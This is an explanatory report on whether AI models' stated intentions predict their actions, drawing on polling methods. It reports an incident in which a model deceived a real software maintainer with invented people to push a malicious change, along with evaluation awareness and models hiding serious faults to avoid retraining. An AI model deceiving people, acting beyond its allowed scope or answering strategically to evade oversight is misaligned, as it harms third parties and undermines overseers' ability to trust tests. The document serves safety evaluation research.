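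|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give, much as adding "possibly" to a survey changes who counts as an intender. A model forced to choose may have only a weak preference or none at all. Allowing neutral answers to the general question removes those cases and leaves the preferences most likely to guide a choice. More capable models also had higher correlations in this version (0.58 across 16 models), but not in the other two.

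Between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers about values were neutral, depending on the model, so even the model with the fewest neutral answers gave a usable answer only about half of the time. A tester would have a better forecast for some conflicts between values and none for the rest.

The low correlations in the last row may be weak evidence of inconsistency, because some models declined to choose in nearly all the dilemmas, leaving too few choices to rank. Leaving out these refusals is also a mistake when predicting conduct, because stopping work or referring a decision to a person is an action, and a forecaster needs to know how often an AI agent will take it.

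Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by instructing each model to follow its own stated ranking in strict order. This helped a few models but made many less consistent, including all the Claude models. The models may have applied the instructions badly, since sixteen ranked values are awkward to follow, but repeating the ranking should have done no harm if they already followed it.

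### A test that reached real people

In the studies of dilemmas, a model's choice had no consequences. The closest comparison between a model's judgement and its conduct in a long task comes from an accident. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a simulated computer network, where they had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how some of the models also acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

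In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
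| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21 per cent of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The true rate is therefore more uncertain than it would be with 43 independent runs, which would put it between about 10 and 35 per cent.

The rate was also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the model's limits, though Mythos 5 sometimes broke the limits even with correct instructions.

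In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the model's actions affected real people and organisations, and adds that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. The incident shows that a model can deceive real people to complete a task without anyone asking it to, but not how often the same model would do so in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and most tasks are very different.

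### Asking the model, then letting it continue

Researchers also cannot tell from one transcript what would have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the most serious run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the agent's history. The AISI researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information, as though the model had learned them earlier in the task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

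The researchers started from the same summary each time and either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. It still attacked in every replay with all 16 pieces added. Someone forecasting from its answers would have expected fewer attacks as the evidence increased, and their forecasts would have become steadily less accurate.

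Every replay began from a run in which Mythos 5 had already prepared to attack. The results therefore show how hard it was to stop at that point, but not how often it would get there, so they do not mean that it nearly always attacks people. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 to judge harm and scope, not to forecast its own behaviour. It might have answered correctly if they had asked what it would do next.

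Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But the size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models improved because of such awareness or because of better training.

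Suspicion could also have made Mythos 5 more likely to attack. The replays were simulations, and a model that had guessed this might see no harm in attacking. However, Mythos 5 had the same summary when it said that an attack would harm a real person, so if it suspected a simulation, the suspicion affected its actions much more than its answers.

The researchers explain this as motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 found bad arguments for what would complete the task. For example, it noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been random mistakes, some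 should have suggested that the maintainer was real.

The models often did not consider the question at all. In runs where they attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A model could give a sound judgement when asked and still not apply it unprompted during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over less reliably to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of that training to test this.

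An explicit prohibition had far more effect than information about the victim did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 per cent.

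## When a correction learned in tests would hold for AI in untested situations

A conversion rule can work even if the answers are wrong or dishonest. For example, Mythos 5 attacked in replays where it said an attack would harm a real person, so a tester could stop treating that answer as a sign of restraint. But the correction works in untested situations only if the gap between answers and behaviour is the same there.

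### The requirement

For every answer a model can give, the following must hold:

P(act | answer, untested situation) = P(act | answer, tested situations)

The forecast can stay accurate even if the mix of answers changes, because the rule predicts more acts when "I would" is a more common answer. The rule fails when the same answer goes with a different chance of acting, as happened with the nonintenders' "no" in the car example. For a tester who wants only an upper limit, it is enough that the chance of acting after a given answer is no higher in the new situations than in the tested ones.

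Companies and pollsters also assume that a correction fitted to past cases will hold for new ones. They are often wrong, but after each launch or election they can measure the error from sales records or voter files and refit the correction. AI developers can do the same for frequent, minor failures, such as giving in to a mistaken user. For an irreversible act, such as an agent destroying the only copy of a hospital's records, they would discover the error only after the harm was done. They therefore have to rely on simulations or milder acts, where the gap between stated and actual behaviour may be different.

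### What 1,000 clean trials rule out

Suppose testers put a model in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, and it always says it would not do some harmful thing and never does it. If its true rate of doing the harmful thing were 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 clean trials would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent, which allows about 300 harmful acts in 100,000 occasions. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one or more harmful acts in 100,000 occasions is below 5 per cent, the testers would need almost 6 million clean trials.

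This limit applies only to the kinds of situation in the test. If 1 per cent of occasions in real use are of an untested kind, and the model might act in all of them, the worst-case limit rises to 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.3 per cent. More trials of the tested kinds would hardly lower it.

The model's statement could lower the limit for the untested occasions, but not by much. Under Manski's bound, a sincere "I would not" is compatible with any probability below one half that the model would do it, even if its estimate of that probability is exact.

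| Evidence | Upper limit | Acts in 100,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean trials, every kind of situation tested | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,000 clean trials, 1% of occasions of an untested kind | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| 1 million clean trials, 1% of an untested kind | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 clean trials, and a sincere "I would not" for the untested 1% | 0.8% | 800 |
| A sincere "I would not" and no trials | 50% | 50,000 |

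The last two rows favour the model, since self-reports made from a description barely predicted behaviour in the nine tests by Blandfort and Pawar. But the worst case, in which a model misbehaves in every unfamiliar situation, is unlikely if the model has behaved well in 1,000 varied ones. To estimate how unlikely, a tester needs evidence about how well behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another.

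### What testers can do that pollsters can't

Testers can collect this evidence much more easily than survey researchers could. They can repeat the question and the situation thousands of times and see each outcome immediately. They can also run some copies without asking the question, as controls. Every copy takes part, so the selection problem that complicated the Seattle voting experiments doesn't arise. Testers can also get an outside view from other models, and the outside view was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

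Testers can also check whether the conversion rule transfers by fitting it on some kinds of situation and measuring its error on kinds they have held back. If the error is repeatedly small, they have some reason to trust the rule in the next unfamiliar situation, although they can run this check only on kinds of situation that are safe to test.

The same study suggests that transfer may be poor. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of their tests, measured how the models behaved in them, and used those rates to predict behaviour in the original tests. The average correlation was only +0.14, and +0.11 when the scenario generator was given the original test questions. The blackmail test and its companion scenarios were an exception, at +0.56. So even a model's behaviour in situations meant to resemble the target was usually a poor guide to where it would misbehave.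 The generated scenarios may have been poor imitations, and the correlations don't show whether the models' average rates carried over better.

### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

Researchers have made more progress with rare behaviour in familiar situations. A model's answers vary when it receives the same query repeatedly, so a query that it refuses today might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces such an answer its elicitation probability. Testers can measure this probability before any failure has occurred.

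Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. In this invented example, the exponent halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour | Source |
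|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failure, but 100,000 queries would almost certainly produce some. The method transforms the probabilities so that the pattern becomes a straight line, fits the line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it.

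The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the chance that the AI would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how high the risk would be for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method forecast too low a risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

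Jones and colleagues also forecast how often instructions to an AI assistant, such as a description of its job and personality, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their predictions of the worst-case probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had raised the probability above one half. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

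All these forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, as they did in the experiments. The method can therefore help narrow the 300 possible acts in the first row of the earlier table, but not the extra 1,000 in the second. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models.

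Later methods measure rare behaviour with fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful answers are more common, and reweights them to estimate the original model's rate for a given query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a mild threshold, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and one in ten of those passes the strictest, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000, which a few hundred trials can be enough to estimate.

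Eshra and colleagues applied their method to excessively long and repetitive answers in twelve models. For the same model and behaviour, the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. The researchers therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, deal with the mismatch between test and use more directly. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release, then compared the prediction with what happened, as pollsters can after each election.

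The simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour after release, and it did much better than simpler forecasts for the kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method also worked with public collections of conversations, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private records.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes imprecise for very rare events. It also draws on what people asked an earlier model, so it will miss uses that only a more capable model makes possible. And one regenerated reply is much shorter than an agent's task of hundreds of steps, each depending on the last.

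### New versions

AI models can change much more between versions than buyers or voters do between surveys. The same company made Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but a correction fitted to Mythos 5 in AISI's replays would have been useless for Opus 5.5, which never attacked.

Developers can retest every new version before release instead of relying on the old correction, but this solves the problem only for situations the tests cover. For untested situations, they still have to assume that any change in the new version's behaviour would also show up in the tests.

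A developer could measure the size of this problem by applying the old rule to each new version before refitting it, and recording the error. After ten releases, it would have a record like the one pollsters have built up since the 1940s, and could widen its limits to match. If the errors were small even when capabilities jumped, the objection would be much weaker.

### Tests that a model recognises

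A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, notes that it can bias test results in either direction. A model may behave well in the test because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The second possibility matters because models can be wrong about whether their situation is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model could sincerely say that it would never attack a real company and then attack one because it believed the company was fictional.

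Many recent models recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that, in all of them, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said it was being tested.

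*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

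If recognition made 43 per cent of the 1,000 clean trials worthless as evidence, 570 would remain and the upper limit would rise modestly, from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The loss would be much worse if the model recognised precisely the tests that offered a chance to do serious harm, because those situations would then be effectively untested.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are being tested, this has limited effect on what they do. However, a model may suspect a test without saying so. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers have no reliable way to match what a model represents internally about its situation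 with what it says and does.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In the OpenAI simulation, which did this, models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real use. This approach helps less with severe acts, because ordinary conversations seldom give models an opportunity to commit them.

The deciding experiment would compare the same situation when the model does and does not detect signs of a test. Researchers could vary this by changing the clues in the prompt or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. To check a rule that converts stated intentions into forecasts of behaviour, they would have to compare how often the model acts after giving a particular answer in each condition. The rule might still hold if detecting a test made both the answers and the behaviour more cautious, but it would not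 if only the answers changed.

### Strategic answers

A model might deny a tendency because it expects an honest answer to lead to retraining or a delayed release. The correction would still work if the model lied consistently. If it always says "I would not" and acts 2 per cent of the time, the correction will convert the denial to 2 per cent. But the correction could fail if the model is candid about small faults and conceals serious ones, because testers can safely collect data only on the small ones.

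Training could produce the same pattern without the model planning it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Such training could improve a model's answers without much changing how it behaves in long tasks.

Indirect questions are a partial solution. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, the answers had a correlation of +0.22 with measured behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports. Models can make this comparison without disclosing how often they produce the behaviour, though comparisons may also just be easier. Testers could use the answers to choose which situations to check first, but not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur.

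To find out whether stakes affect the answers, testers could tell some randomly chosen copies of the model that their replies will decide whether it is released, and tell the others that the replies are for research. They would then put all the copies in the same situation and compare their behaviour. If denials were more common in the first group but its behaviour was no better, a correction learned from low-stakes questions would be too optimistic for high-stakes ones. If the two groups answered and behaved alike, there would be less reason to worry, provided the copies believed what they were told.

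### A thousand copies of one model

The calculation for 1,000 clean trials assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers instead ran 20 copies of the model in each of 50 situations. If the situation largely determines what the model does, the copies will nearly always agree, and the testers will learn about as much as they would from 50 trials. The upper limit is then about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Averaging over copies removes random variation but not shared error, just as averaging polls did.

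Shared errors also affect whether harm would be spread out or happen all at once. An average rate of 1 per cent could mean about 1,000 separate harmful acts over 100,000 occasions, in which case the developer would probably see an early one and could step in. It could also mean a 1 per cent chance of some event, such as a change to widely used software, that makes every copy act harmfully at once. The record would then show no harmful acts until the event happened. This is the problem of aggregate shocks that Manski described.

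Testers can spread their trials over many situations, and the results will show how much this matters. If copies in the same situation disagree about as often as copies in different situations, the runs are close to independent. If copies in the same situation nearly always agree, testers should count situations instead of runs. Using several models as an outside view helps only if the models fail in different places, which testers can check. Neither check can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the test situations.

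### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts this kind of inference for catastrophic harm. It argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (aims its developers did not intend) throughout its behaviour. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that harmful tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts.

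METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

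The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says there were no redactions and the conclusions did not change before publication.

A model's limited capability is a stronger reason for confidence than its statements, because the limit holds whatever those statements are and whether or not the model recognises the test. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. A developer would then have to rely on its methods for detecting harmful tendencies, and METR doubted those methods.

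Researchers can test those methods by training harmful tendencies into models and seeing how many an independent team finds. Suppose the team finds nine out of ten and raises no false alarms. If a new model had a 10 per cent chance of hiding such a tendency and the team found nothing, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. If the team had found only half of the planted tendencies, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that tendencies arising by accident are as easy to find as planted ones, but the planted ones may well be easier.
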